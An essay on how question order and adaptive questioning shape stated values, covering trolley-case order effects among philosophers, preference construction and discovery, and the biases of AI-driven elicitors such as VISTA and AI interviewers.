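Rini objects in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that philosophers already know the trolley cases. Those who have settled on an answer can recall it, and the order of the questions shouldn't change what they remember. The people whose answers changed may therefore never have settled on one. Rini also suggests that philosophers might use intuitions better without having better ones. Their first reactions might be as unreliable as everyone else's, but they might build their theories only on judgements that they hold confidently and that stay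 the same over time.

The 2015 study addressed part of this objection, since philosophers who reported stable opinions were as susceptible to order effects as the rest. But people may not know how stable their opinions are, and professionals may be reluctant to admit that theirs are unstable. A better test would be to ask philosophers about the same cases months apart and check whether those who gave the same answers resisted the order effect.

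Later work is slightly more favourable to philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five effects of how a moral problem is presented. One case asked whether a man should divert a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople's agreement depended on whether the question mentioned the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed, while the philosophers showed no significant effect. But the wording of a problem like the one about the disease affected both groups.

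Horvath and Wiegmann think the shark case shows a real advantage for the philosophers, but Wiegmann has conceded that the result would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests. Across all five cases, the difference between the groups was not significant. *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* proposes asking under what conditions philosophers' expertise works, rather than whether they have it. That seems a better question, though few experiments have addressed it.

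Question order may also leave some moral judgements unaffected. Andow (2019), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, asked people what counts for or against an action, not whether the action is permissible. A person's verdict on Switch might change with the order of the questions, even if they always agree that the death of an innocent person counts against flipping the switch. Andow concludes that anyone who thinks judgements about what counts are as unstable as verdicts now has to show it, but does not claim to have proved them reliable. In one experiment, 90% agreed that saving five lives counted in favour of Switch, compared with 69% for a version of Push, although both actions save the same five lives. Some participants apparently did not separate the reasons for an action from their verdict on it.

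Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood ask whether a changed answer is a mistake. It is reasonable for a person to judge a case differently because of something they learned from the previous one. When Ruth hears about the prying city employee before she considers phone records, she may notice a risk she would have overlooked. Reading Push first may similarly remind people that flipping a switch also kills someone who was in no danger. Horne and Livengood reserve the term "genuine ordering effects" for differences that remain once everyone has seen all the cases. They add that judgements of what we see and hear also depend on order, and nobody concludes from this that we should stop trusting our senses.

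Updating is a plausible explanation for people who are new to the cases, but less plausible for ethicists, who are unlikely to learn anything about trolley cases from a short questionnaire. It also can't explain why philosophers in 2012 disagreed about the doctrine after reading all the same cases. That finding meets Horne and Livengood's standard for a genuine ordering effect, but it failed to replicate in 2015, which strengthens their objection. A direct test would let participants revise both ratings after seeing both cases. If people were only updating, the two groups should end up with the same ratings.

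Horne and Livengood also doubt that the experiments have any lasting influence on philosophers' beliefs. Schwitzgebel agrees, but thinks the instability is itself the problem, because a philosopher may lean one way one time and the other way the next.

### Unger's path to a different verdict

The order in which philosophers meet cases, in lectures and in print, may affect their judgments too. Many philosophers accept diverting the trolley in *Loop*, a version of Switch in which the sidetrack curves back towards the five, so that only the body of the person on it stops the trolley. In 2008 Michael Otsuka wondered whether they accept this because they first met Loop alongside Switch. He showed students a case like Push and then a new looping case, and most of those who gave an opinion rejected both. Schwitzgebel mentions that he and Cushman did a preliminary check of published papers and found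 no strong link between the order of the cases and the papers' conclusions.

Peter Unger arranged cases deliberately. In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), he considers a heavy man on roller skates whom you could send into a trolley's path by remote control, killing him but saving the people further down the track. Most people reject this when the only alternative is to do nothing. Unger then describes a situation with four options:

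- If you do nothing, the trolley kills six people.
- If you change a switch, it kills three people on another track.
- If you send a second trolley into it, the two people trapped aboard the second trolley die.
- If you start the heavy man's skates, he alone dies.

Unger reports that people now tend to approve of using the skater. Changing the switch seems acceptable, as it does in the ordinary Switch case. Sacrificing two people then seems better than sacrificing three, and sacrificing one seems better still. A reader who agrees with each step has accepted what she would have refused at the start, and may find it hard to explain why removing the two middle options should make it wrong again.

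Unger thinks the refusal was the distorted answer. He argues that with only two options, people see the skater as an uninvolved bystander, and that the extra options correct this by making everyone seem equally involved. A critic could say that the extra options distract readers from what is wrong with using the man's body as a brake. Whichever verdict better represents the reader's values, Unger's choice of options changed the answer without a false statement or a leading question.

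Unger's evidence was informal, and Wiegmann and colleagues' five-case series shows that intermediate cases don't always have this effect. People who moved gradually from Switch to Push were no more willing to accept Push than those who started with it. But Unger puts his intermediate steps into a single situation, where the reader compares one death directly with two, three and six. Each case in the series offered only one way to act, so participants never made that comparison. Horvath and Wiegmann mention later evidence that irrelevant extra options influence the judgements of moral philosophers too.

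## Did the person hold the value before being asked, and which answer should count?

Unger and his critics disagree about which verdict better represents a reader's values, but both sides assume that the reader had a value before she read the cases. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* quotes a joke about three baseball umpires that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used to set out three views of what values are. One umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Likewise, people might have values that they report as best they can, perhaps with some bias, they might know their values outright, as they know the multiplication table, or they might form them while answering.

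### A true value, measured with error

If people hold a value before they are asked about it, a question measures that value. Strack and Schwarz write in *Asking Questions* that psychologists who design personality tests treat each answer as a true value plus a random error. These psychologists ask many questions on one subject so that the errors cancel out, and the person doesn't need to know her true value. Survey researchers also spoke of true values and errors, but their standard view through the 1980s was that people could look inward and report an attitude much as they report their age. On that view, a wrong answer had to be a lie, usually told to make a good impression.

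Order effects didn't fit this assumption, since a question about birth defects is unlikely to make people more or less honest about abortion. Strack and Schwarz prefer to treat interviews as conversations, in which people use the question order and the answer options to infer what the questioner wants to know. In one study they describe, 61.5% of respondents chose "to think for themselves" from a list when asked what best prepares children for life. Without a list, only 4.6% gave a similar answer. The list may just have reminded people of something they already valued, so the result doesn't rule out a true value.

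A more careful version of this view separates two kinds of error. If $v$ is the person's value before questioning, $b_p$ the shift caused by questioning path $p$, and $e$ a random error, the answer is

$$y_p = v + b_p + e$$

Asking many similar questions on one path removes $e$ but leaves the shift $b_p$. Comparing two paths reveals the difference between their shifts, but not $v$ itself, because adding ten to $v$ and subtracting ten from the shift on every path would leave each answer the same. To find $v$, a researcher needs to check the answers against something outside the interview, such as what the person later does. For a novel hypothetical, there is usually nothing to check them against.

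### Preferences formed while answering

Slovic argues that people state *constructed preferences*, which they form while answering instead of retrieving them ready-made. His main evidence is the *preference reversal*, in which people rank two options one way when they choose between them and the other way when they put a price on each.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic showed this in a Las Vegas casino, in a 1973 study. One bet gave an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1-in-12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10-in-12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average. Gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, about 88% asked more for the long shot. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still asked more for the long shot.

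Someone with such preferences can lose money without gambling. Suppose a woman values the long shot at 12 chips and the safer bet at 8, but would choose the safer bet over the long shot. An experimenter sells her the long shot for 12 chips, lets her swap it for the safer bet, and buys that back for 8, leaving her with no bet and four fewer chips than she started with.

Reversals probably happen because people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, while people choosing focus more on the odds. When Slovic and colleagues replaced the money with prizes such as a dinner for two, which are harder to use as a starting price, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Slovic points out that knowing people price the long shot too high relative to their choices doesn't tell us that the choices are right. A defender of true values could argue that the choice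 shows the real preference and the price distorts it, but would need other evidence.

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, conclude that people who design surveys about rivers or wilderness should work like architects, helping respondents build a defensible value, rather than like archaeologists, uncovering what is already there. Simon (2008) also credits the comparison to John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade. Baruch Fischhoff, who worked with Slovic and Lichtenstein, likewise argued that a questioner who wants to know what someone really feels about an unfamiliar issue may have to help create the answer.

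### Query theory

In 2007 Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed *query theory*, an account of how people construct values. In this account, people value something by asking themselves a series of questions. The first question brings up many reasons. Recalling those reasons makes competing ones harder to recall, so the next question brings up fewer, and the balance of reasons decides the value.

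They applied this theory to the well-known finding that people who have just been given a mug typically ask at least twice as much to part with it as other people think it is worth. On this theory, a seller first asks herself why she should keep the mug, and only then why she might prefer the money, while someone without a mug considers the money first. Both may know the same facts about mugs, but the seller recalls more of the mug's good points.

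To test this, Johnson and colleagues had people write down their reasons before setting a price. They compared sellers with *choosers*, who could take either the mug or an amount of cash, so their price stands in for a buying price even though they spent no money. Sellers and choosers listed different reasons, and these reasons predicted their prices. The researchers then told people what order to answer the inner questions in. Sellers set higher prices than choosers when each group followed its usual order, but the gap disappeared when both groups reversed it. Changing the order could also produce a similar gap among people who owned nothing.

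The result has held up in part. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined 27 papers on how descriptions of a choice affect what people choose. Manipulating the order of the inner questions cut the effect of the description by more than half, from 0.92 standard deviations to 0.39. The description changed the order of people's thoughts by only 0.34 standard deviations, which seems too little to explain the whole effect on their choices, unless written lists of thoughts are a poor record of their order. Two of the four authors, Johnson and Elke Weber, helped develop the theory, so independent tests would be welcome.

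The usual rival explanation of the mug gap is *loss aversion*, the idea that people dislike giving something up more than they like gaining it. Ericson and Fuster reviewed the evidence and still considered loss aversion the leading explanation, but thought it might need revising. The two accounts may be compatible, since fear of losing the mug could make sellers think of its good points first.

In Ruth's interview, the case she heard last could decide which question she asks herself first. With the prying employee fresh in her mind, she first considers what might go wrong if the city stored phone records, and then thinks of fewer crimes the records might solve. Under query theory, she may have been concerned about both crime and misuse for years without reaching a verdict on phone records until the pollster asked.

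### Preferences found through practice

Charles Plott, an economist, drew a different lesson from such results. He and David Grether had published an experiment in 1979 that was meant to discredit the research on preference reversals. They paid participants, let them say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions in case people behaved oddly for psychologists, but the reversals persisted. According to Slovic, two teams eliminated them in the 1990s. Grether belonged to one of the teams, and both used markets where people repeated their decisions, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent.

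Plott set out the *discovered preference hypothesis* in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that people have stable preferences but have to find out what they are. People act on impulse in an unfamiliar task, but with practice, feedback and something at stake, their choices become more considered and more consistent. On this view, early answers are poor evidence of what someone wants.

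Plott and Kathryn Zeiler later applied this idea to the price gap. When they carefully explained the pricing procedure to participants and let them practice, the gap for mugs disappeared. In a paper excerpted in *Is the Endowment Effect Real?*, they concluded that such gaps "do not reflect a fundamental feature of human preferences".

### Which predictions have held up

The three views agree on a lot, so most single experiments can't decide between them. The table shows where their predictions differ.

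| | True value plus error | Construction | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and novel cases | Novel cases may cause more error, but a value exists for both | The path matters most in novel cases | Answers to novel cases are erratic until people gain experience |
| Repeated questions | Answers scatter around one value | Answers may become consistent, but different paths can lead to different values | With feedback, answers settle on the same value whatever the path |
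| Strongly held values | Little error | The path matters little, unless people must express the value in an unfamiliar form | The path matters little once people have practised |

People are less easily swayed when they are familiar with the subject, as all three views predict. Anchors have more influence on prices for unfamiliar things, and a block of questions about inflation more than doubled support for a bill that hardly anyone had heard of. But familiarity doesn't fully protect people, since arbitrary numbers also changed what students would pay for chocolates. Gregory and colleagues describe a continuum from groceries, which people buy every week, through cars and houses to clean air and endangered species, which nobody buys. Most hypotheticals about police powers or human rights for Neanderthals are near the unfamiliar end.

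Repeated questioning is a better test than market experience of whether someone already held a value. The markets that eliminated preference reversals show that people can learn to be consistent, but a person who loses money whenever her prices contradict her choices has a reason to make them match even if she had no preference to begin with. An experiment John List published in 2004 raises a similar doubt. He gave people at a sports-card market either a mug or a chocolate bar and let them swap. Inexperienced visitors tended to keep what they had been given, while experienced card traders swapped much more freely. The traders had practised with cards, so they had probably learned to trade without reluctance rather than discovered how much they liked mugs.

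To show that practice uncovers an existing preference, researchers would have to give people different starting points and find that their answers converge. In Ariely and colleagues' work on coherent arbitrariness, groups given different anchors still asked for different prices in an auction, which is evidence against convergence. But the participants had little practice, and a longer market might have brought their prices together. For many hypothetical questions, nobody can run a longer market. Ruth will never live through two versions of her city and learn which one she prefers, so even if Plott is right about mugs, practice can do little to reveal her preference.

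A strongly held value can be firm in one respect and not in another. In a 1979 study that Gregory and colleagues describe, people judged how serious a loss to society a death from each of 34 causes was by comparing it with a standard loss, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other. Both groups ranked the causes in nearly the same order (correlation 0.94), with deaths from smoking and drinking at the bottom and deaths from pesticides and nuclear accidents at the top. But they also used nearly the same multipliers, even though one standard was 100 times the other. A death from alcohol counted as 0.91 of the $1,000,000 standard and 0.89 of the $10,000 standard, which implies a loss of about $910,000 or $8,900.

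Gregory and colleagues take this to mean that people had firm views about which deaths are worse but no dollar figure in mind. Some respondents may have ignored the standard and compared the deaths with one another, but that would be hard if they had a figure in mind. A Toronto study suggests something similar. Residents would pay almost as much to maintain fishing in the lakes of one small area as in all the lakes of Ontario. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch, who ran the study, thought people were paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. Gregory and colleagues think people cared about the lakes but had never put a money value on them.

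The moral dilemmas fit this pattern less well. Judgements of Push, which people seem to hold firmly, moved less than judgements of Switch. But question order affected philosophers who said they had a stable opinion as much as it affected the rest, so a person saying she holds a value strongly is not a reliable sign that questioning won't move it.

The evidence suggests that people often already have real concerns and a rough ranking of familiar things, but work out amounts and answers to difficult questions when someone asks. Before the interview, Ruth probably cared about both bombings and prying officials, but she may not have had a preference about whether her city should store records of everyone's movements.

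### Five rules for Ruth's two verdicts

Ruth's city still has to decide which of her answers to act on, and psychology alone can't settle that. She says no to storing phone records when she considers the bomb before the employee, and yes when she considers the employee first. Both orders are fair in the ordinary sense, because they present the same cases accurately and without slanted wording. Suppose she would also have said yes if the pollster had asked about the records before anything else.

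Armstrong would start with that first answer, because in *One-step hypothetical preferences* he wants something as close as possible to an "unvarnished initial reaction". Under this rule, neither of Ruth's later verdicts counts and the city records a yes. The rule removes the effect of earlier questions, but the question about phone records still influences her because it mentions the police and violent crime but not misuse. If the construction view is right, she also constructs her first answer, but from fewer considerations. The rule also discards an objection that she would have thought important a minute later. Armstrong can accept some of these problems because he treats first reactions as data for working out a person's preferences, not as final verdicts.

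The commenter who questioned Armstrong's violin example would give more weight to an answer reached after longer thought. To do this with Ruth, the pollster would show her both cases together, give her time, and let her revise her answers. If she reaches the same verdict whichever case she saw first, the city has a good reason to accept it, and a better one than any single quick answer would give.

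People do seem willing to do this work. *Eliciting public values for complex policy decisions* describes two forums in which members of the West German public considered long-term energy policy. The organisers compared participants' intuitive judgements with formal models built from their views on separate aspects of the problem. The two often conflicted, and participants were eager to reconcile them. They might have done so differently if the questioning had started differently. In the trolley experiments, telling people to reflect did not reduce the order effect, and people who gave reasons for an answer they had not given moved further towards it. Two versions of Ruth might each think hard and become more confident in opposite verdicts, and the city could not use the rule to choose between them. Someone also has to decide when she has thought for long enough.

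Averaging over paths avoids relying on any one of them, and it is the natural choice if order only adds errors that cancel out around a true value. But Ruth's two paths lead to a yes and a no, which average to an even split, so the city still has no answer. With amounts, the average depends on the method. Ruth said 90 days after hearing about a city that kept records for two years, and might have said 15 after hearing about one that kept them for a week. The ordinary mean is 52.5 days, but if anchors multiply her answers instead of adding to them, the geometric mean of about 37 days makes more sense. The result also depends on which paths the questioner includes, and adding another fair path about a solved murder could break the tie.

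Averaging sensible answers can even produce an impossible policy. Suppose Ruth would have the city store only phone records on one path, only camera footage on a second, and both on a third. She supports storing phone records on two of the three paths and footage on two, but both on only one. A city that followed the majority on each question would store the phone records, store the footage, and not store both.

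Ruth may have views about which of her answers to trust. Armstrong calls such views *meta-preferences* and would let them guide the choice. If Ruth believes that people should judge police powers by the worst use an official could make of them, that belief favours her no. This has an advantage over averaging because it relies on her standards, not the questioner's choice of weights. But the pollster has to ask about her standards too, and her answer might depend on the path. After thinking about the bomb, she might say instead that a single scandal shouldn't decide public policy. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in their first study, but not their second, that the order of cases changed which principle philosophers endorsed, so it is unclear how much more stable principles are than verdicts. A sensible check is to ask about her standards on both paths and use them only if they agree.

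The remaining option is to report a range. The pollster would tell the city that Ruth said yes on one path and no on the other, and that on both paths she let the police read the bomber's messages and condemned the employee. This keeps the stable part of her answers without inventing a verdict she may never have had. The range covers only the paths tried, so new paths can widen it but not narrow it.

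I would not expect a council to be satisfied with that, but Ruth's case shows why forcing a single answer is worse.

A city must either store the records or not, so it needs a default for when the range includes both answers. Ruth's range counts as a no if the police get a new power only when people accept it on every fair path, and as a yes if the city goes ahead unless people object on every path. The city can't tell from her answers which default is right, and it should openly defend its choice as a decision about who bears the risk of a mistake. Before the city uses a default, the pollster can show Ruth both verdicts and ask which one she stands by. If she gives the same reply on both paths, the city has an answer she has endorsed, even if she did not hold it before the interview.

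## What changes when each question depends on the last answer?

So far, Ruth's pollster has fixed the questions and their order before meeting her. An adaptive elicitor instead uses each answer to choose the next question. This can make an interview much shorter, but it adds three problems. Errors in early answers affect which questions follow. People with different views get different questions in different orders, so order effects may not cancel out across a group. The elicitor also decides, separately for each person, which considerations come up.

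### Choosing the next question

Most adaptive elicitors start with a probability distribution over what the person may value, usually based on other people's answers. They estimate how much information each possible question would yield, ask the one with the highest estimate, and use the answer to update the distribution. They repeat these steps until no remaining question would add much.

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that adapts a language model's replies to a user's values. The system represents those values as 32 numbers and keeps a probability distribution over them, because a few answers can't determine them exactly. Xu and colleagues trained it on answers from 3,956 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and science.

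VISTA picks questions by their *expected predictive information gain*, a measure that Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*. A question scores highly if its answer should make the program more certain about how the person would answer other questions. The score of a question $x$ is

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*,\,y}\big[\,H[p(y_* \mid x_*)] - H[p(y_* \mid x_*, x, y)]\,\big]$$

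Here $y$ is the answer to $x$, $x_*$ is one of the questions whose answers the program is meant to predict, and $y_*$ is the answer to $x_*$. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, it is one bit when both answers are equally likely and zero when the answer is certain. The formula takes the current uncertainty about $y_*$ and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain once $y$ was known. Since $y$ isn't known yet, the program averages over the possible answers to $x$. It also averages over the questions it is meant to predict.

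Suppose an elicitor wants to predict whether Ruth would let her city store phone records, and thinks she is equally likely to be a supporter or an opponent. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 95% of supporters and 85% of opponents would let the police read the bomber's messages, while 40% of supporters and only 5% of opponents would accept the prying employee's behaviour for the sake of having the records. The two groups differ more about the employee, so asking about him would reduce the elicitor's uncertainty by 0.14 bits on average, compared with 0.02 bits for asking about the bomber. The elicitor therefore asks about the employee. Ruth says no, which lowers the chance that she is a supporter from 50% to 39%.

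In a test on 848 other respondents to the World Values Survey, VISTA stopped after an average of 8.1 of the 131 questions. Those answers gave about 94% of the improvement in predictions that came from using all of a respondent's answers. On a smaller American survey about science, medicine and beliefs about the world, it stopped after a quarter of the questions, and those answers gave 62.5% of the improvement.

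However, the respondents in these tests had already completed the surveys, and VISTA looked up their answers one at a time, so nobody answered questions in the order it chose. The results show that eight answers can predict many others, but not that people would have given the same eight answers if VISTA had interviewed them.

### A search with no contradictions

A live interview that searches for the price someone would pay can go wrong if the first figure mentioned affects every later answer. Suppose a man would pay $50 a year to protect a wood, but each judgement he makes is 0.7 times that value plus 0.3 times the first figure he hears. He answers as if the wood were worth $65 a year to him if that figure is $100, and $38 if it is $10.

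The program halves its offer after a no and doubles it after a yes. Once the respondent's answer changes, it offers the midpoint between the highest offer they have accepted and the lowest they have refused.

| Question | Search opening at $100 | Answer | Search opening at $10 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | No | $10.00 | Yes |
| 2 | $50.00 | Yes | $20.00 | Yes |
| 3 | $75.00 | No | $40.00 | No |
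| 4 | $62.50 | Yes | $30.00 | Yes |
| 5 | $68.75 | No | $35.00 | Yes |
| 6 | $65.63 | No | $37.50 | Yes |
| 7 | $64.06 | Yes | $38.75 | No |

With more questions, the first search ends at $65 and the second at $38. In each search, the man accepts every offer below a certain price and refuses every offer above it, so his answers are consistent. Surveys that suggest a first bid have the same starting-point bias, but a longer search makes the wrong figure look more precise.

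A program designed only to gain information would make this mistake too. If it assumes that the man's answers depend only on his value and the current offer, its most informative question is the offer he seems equally likely to accept or refuse. Its first offer is therefore the midpoint of its initial beliefs about his value, and that offer becomes his anchor. If the program starts at $100, it rules out his true value of $50 at the fourth question, when he accepts $62.50, because it assumes that someone who values the wood at $50 would never accept that offer. If it starts at $10, it rules out the true value at the third question, when he refuses $40. Its uncertainty keeps shrinking after that, so it registers progress even though it has already ruled out the true value.

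Bickford Smith and colleagues state the assumption behind this error openly. Their method treats answers as independent once the model's parameters, $\theta$, are known:

$$p(y_1, y_2 \mid x_1, x_2, \theta) = p(y_1 \mid x_1, \theta)\,p(y_2 \mid x_2, \theta)$$

Assuming that earlier questions don't affect later answers is reasonable when a program is learning to label photographs, because labelling one photograph doesn't change what is in the next. The assumption is wrong for people whose answers about Al Gore depend on whether they have just been asked about Bill Clinton. VISTA also makes this assumption, since it predicts each answer from only the person's estimated values and the current question.

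A better model would include the carry-over. Given a weight of 0.3 for the opening figure, the program could calculate $(65 - 0.3 \times 100)/0.7 = 50$ in the first search and $(38 - 0.3 \times 10)/0.7 = 50$ in the second. But one interview isn't enough to estimate the weight. A final price of $65 after an opening of $100 fits a value of $50 with a weight of 0.3, a value of $30 with a weight of 0.5, or a value of $65 with no anchoring. As with first bids in surveys, an experiment could estimate the average weight across many people, but that average may be wrong for him.

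Some selectors aim for certainty even more directly. *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (Du, Dwork and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that questions job-seekers to find out whether they have a particular skill. Training rewards the program's question selector for leading to confident predictions, correct or not. A separate part of the system learns to predict correctly from examples with known answers, which gives the confidence some basis. No such examples exist for how much the man values the wood.

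### When an early error chooses the next question

Choosing each question based on earlier answers can bias the results even if the earlier questions have no effect on the person. Hauser and Toubia (2005) showed this in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, a study of a widely used commercial method. In this method, shoppers compare two versions of a product and say how strongly they prefer one, and researchers calculate how much each feature is worth to them. The software uses each shopper's earlier answers to pick pairs she should like about equally.

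A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the bias arises. A pocket on a laptop bag is worth 12 points to a shopper, and a handle is worth 10. The software first asks her how much more the pocket is worth than the handle. The correct answer is 2, but her answer is equally likely to be 4 too high or 4 too low. The software then asks what the feature that looks less valuable from her first answer is worth, and she answers correctly.

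| First answer | Next question | Estimate for handle | Estimate for pocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket worth 6 more | Handle | 10 | 16 |
| Handle worth 2 more | Pocket | 14 | 12 |
| Average | | 12 | 14 |

Both estimates are 2 points too high on average, although her errors average zero. That is 20% too high for the handle and 17% for the pocket. A fixed questionnaire that always asked about the handle second would give the correct averages, 10 for the handle and 12 for the pocket.

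Hauser and Toubia compare this bias to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. When software picks the pair that looks most evenly balanced, the pair often looks that way partly because of errors in earlier answers. In their simulations the bias was about 12% to 18%, while earlier published evidence put it at 6.6% on average. The bias grew over the first 20 or so questions and then levelled off. It disappeared when they kept the same questions but generated new random errors for the answers, so it came from the link between errors and later questions.

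Hauser and Toubia also report how real shoppers valued features of a laptop bag. The average value of a handle was $27.91 among 80 people who got adaptive questions and $15.54 among 88 who got fixed ones. A company that could add a handle for $20 would make opposite decisions depending on which questionnaire it used. The groups contained different people and the estimates were noisy, so this gap is only suggestive. They consider the bias modest in most cases and easy to avoid. Another adaptive method, which asks about whatever is most uncertain instead of seeking evenly balanced pairs, had a bias of at most 1%.

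In a reply, Qing Liu and colleagues (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, argued that a Bayesian analyst can ignore how the software chose the questions. The reason is easier to see if we write out the probability of a whole interview, given the shopper's values $\theta$:

$$p(\text{interview} \mid \theta) = \prod_t p(x_t \mid \text{earlier answers})\;p(y_t \mid x_t, \theta)$$

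The first factor describes how the software chooses each question. It doesn't contain $\theta$, so once the analyst has the earlier answers, the choice of question adds no information about the shopper. Only the second factor matters for estimating $\theta$, and it is the same as it would be for a fixed questionnaire. This answers Hauser and Toubia's problem well if the analyst has a correct model of how people answer. But it doesn't help with the man and the wood, because his answers also depend on the opening figure, which the second factor leaves out.

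The worry that small errors add up under questioning is much older than marketing research. In Plato's *Republic* (487b–c), Adeimantus complains to Socrates that people who answer his questions feel "led astray a little at each step in the argument". Eventually their earlier opinions seem to be turned upside down, and they end up like weak draughts players with no piece left to move. Socrates is also an adaptive questioner, since he chooses his questions in light of the answers. Adeimantus doesn't show that the conclusions are false, because people can also feel trapped by a sound argument. But people who suspect that they conceded too much can go back over their concessions, whereas the man with the wood would find nothing to take back.

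### Different questions for different people

When a pollster randomises the order of a fixed questionnaire, everyone has the same chance of getting each order, whatever their views. The order may shift overall support, but it need not distort comparisons between groups. An adaptive elicitor chooses the order based on people's answers, so the order effects depend on their views.

Suppose that 45% of people who condemn the prying employee would support storing phone records, compared with 55% of people who excuse him. An elicitor follows up with more cases of misuse for the first group and more unsolved crimes for the second. If these follow-ups lower support by 10 points in the first group and raise it by 10 in the second, support will be 35% and 65%, and the difference will grow from 10 points to 30. If the elicitor instead challenges each group with the other group's cases, support could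 be 55% and 45%, which reverses the original difference. Surveying more people would not remove either error.

Combining people's answers can also bias the estimates, even when there are no order effects. In the laptop example, the software's second question is about the feature the shopper seems to value less. Across many shoppers, the answers about handles therefore come mostly from people who don't care much for handles. When Hauser and Toubia simulated shoppers with different tastes and pooled their answers in a single analysis, the estimates were 41% lower than with fixed questions. This bias is in the opposite direction to the winner's curse, but Hauser and Toubia warn against assuming that the two will cancel out.

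Du and colleagues deal with a related problem by adjusting their predictions so that errors have little correlation with job-seekers' personality traits. This adjustment requires knowing which people in the training data really have the skill being predicted. The nearest substitute when eliciting values is to ask some people the questions in a fixed or random order and compare their results with everyone else's.

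### The questions that never come up

Whoever writes a fixed questionnaire also chooses which considerations to raise, but chooses once for everyone, and anyone can read the questions. An adaptive elicitor chooses again for each person. In a typical interview, VISTA asked fewer than 11 of its 131 available questions, and two people could finish without having considered the same issues.

The elicitor in Ruth's case skipped the question about the bomber because almost everyone answers it the same way. With only the employee in mind, Ruth says no to storing phone records, but she would have said yes if the elicitor had asked about the bomber after the employee. The elicitor valued the bomber question at only 0.02 bits, a figure that measures how much her answer would reveal but not what the question would bring to her mind. A selector that chooses questions only for the information in their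 answers will tend to drop considerations that people agree on, even if these would affect their judgement of a harder case.

The choice of questions also depends on which answers the elicitor is trying to predict. Somebody has to decide which of these target questions, the $x_*$ in the formula, to include and how much weight to give each. A selector built to predict views on crime will choose different questions from one built to predict views on government abuse. Either choice may look neutral to Ruth, who sees only a series of sensible questions.

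Du and colleagues keep some control by asking job-seekers questions from a fixed set written by people rather than a language model, so anyone concerned can inspect them in advance. A fixed set would prevent an elicitor from inventing a slanted question for Ruth, but she could still get a one-sided selection from a balanced set.

### Do adaptive follow-ups reveal more?

These problems might be worth accepting if adaptive questions revealed much more about people. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared adaptive AI interviews with fixed questions on the same platform. They randomly assigned home-improvement customers to one of the two formats to talk about windows and doors. The AI could ask the 139 people in the adaptive group follow-up questions, while the 154 people in the fixed group recorded one answer to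 each question.

The adaptive interviews produced longer answers that covered more themes in more depth, and they uncovered more customer needs for the same budget. Deng and colleagues then gave a language model each participant's interview, along with background information, and had it predict how the person would rate real advertisements and rank marketing claims. The predictions were no more accurate after adaptive interviews than after fixed ones.

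In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) ran a similar test with moral and social dilemmas. An AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour, asking ten main questions and then three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants then chose what they would do in 25 dilemmas, and the researchers used a language model to try to predict those choices from the interviews. Twenty-six of the participants also answered four fixed follow-ups, so the researchers could compare both kinds of question on the same people.

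| What the prediction used | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Main questions and adaptive follow-ups | 26 | 40.2% |
| Main questions and fixed follow-ups | 26 | 39.4% |
| Main questions and adaptive follow-ups | 46 | 40.0% |
| No information about the person | 46 | 39.2% |
| Most common answer among the other participants | 46 | 40.7% |

The difference between adaptive and fixed follow-ups was 0.7 points, with a confidence interval from −2.8 to +4.2 (p = 0.683). Even the full interview did no better than guessing that each person would choose the most common answer. The sample was small, so a modest benefit is possible, but a large one is unlikely.

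Su and colleagues had a second language model examine 453 wrong predictions to find out why they failed. In 85% of cases, it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. People had described their fears, habits and general values, but these rarely showed what they would do in a particular dilemma. Ruth could talk for an hour about caring about both privacy and safety without revealing whether she would store the phone records.

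The follow-ups did add information about personality. Su and colleagues asked the model for two guesses at each person's Myers-Briggs personality type. With the adaptive follow-ups, at least one guess matched the type the person had reported for 54% of participants, up from 33% without them. VISTA's better results on the World Values Survey may therefore depend less on adaptive questioning in general than on having thousands of other people's answers to the same survey, which show how one answer predicts another.

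Su and colleagues acknowledge that the interview may have influenced people's choices, because everyone answered the dilemmas after it. The fixed follow-ups came after the dilemmas, so they could not have influenced those choices. If people had strongly adjusted their choices to match what they had just told the interviewer, the interviews should have predicted those choices better than they did. That is weak evidence against a large effect, but the interview could still have changed people's choices in ways the transcript doesn't reveal. A direct test would randomly assign people to adaptive questions, fixed questions or no interview, and then compare their choices.

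## What have experiments with AI interviewers found?

Companies and researchers already use AI interviewers on a large scale. In one week of December 2025, 80,508 people in 159 countries talked to an interviewer built by Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. The participants were Claude users, and Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports what they said they hoped and feared AI might do. Anthropic had first tried the tool on 1,250 professionals. Anthropic reports that the answers help shape how it builds Claude. Because everyone in the December study talked to the AI, the results can't show whether the interviewer affected what people said.

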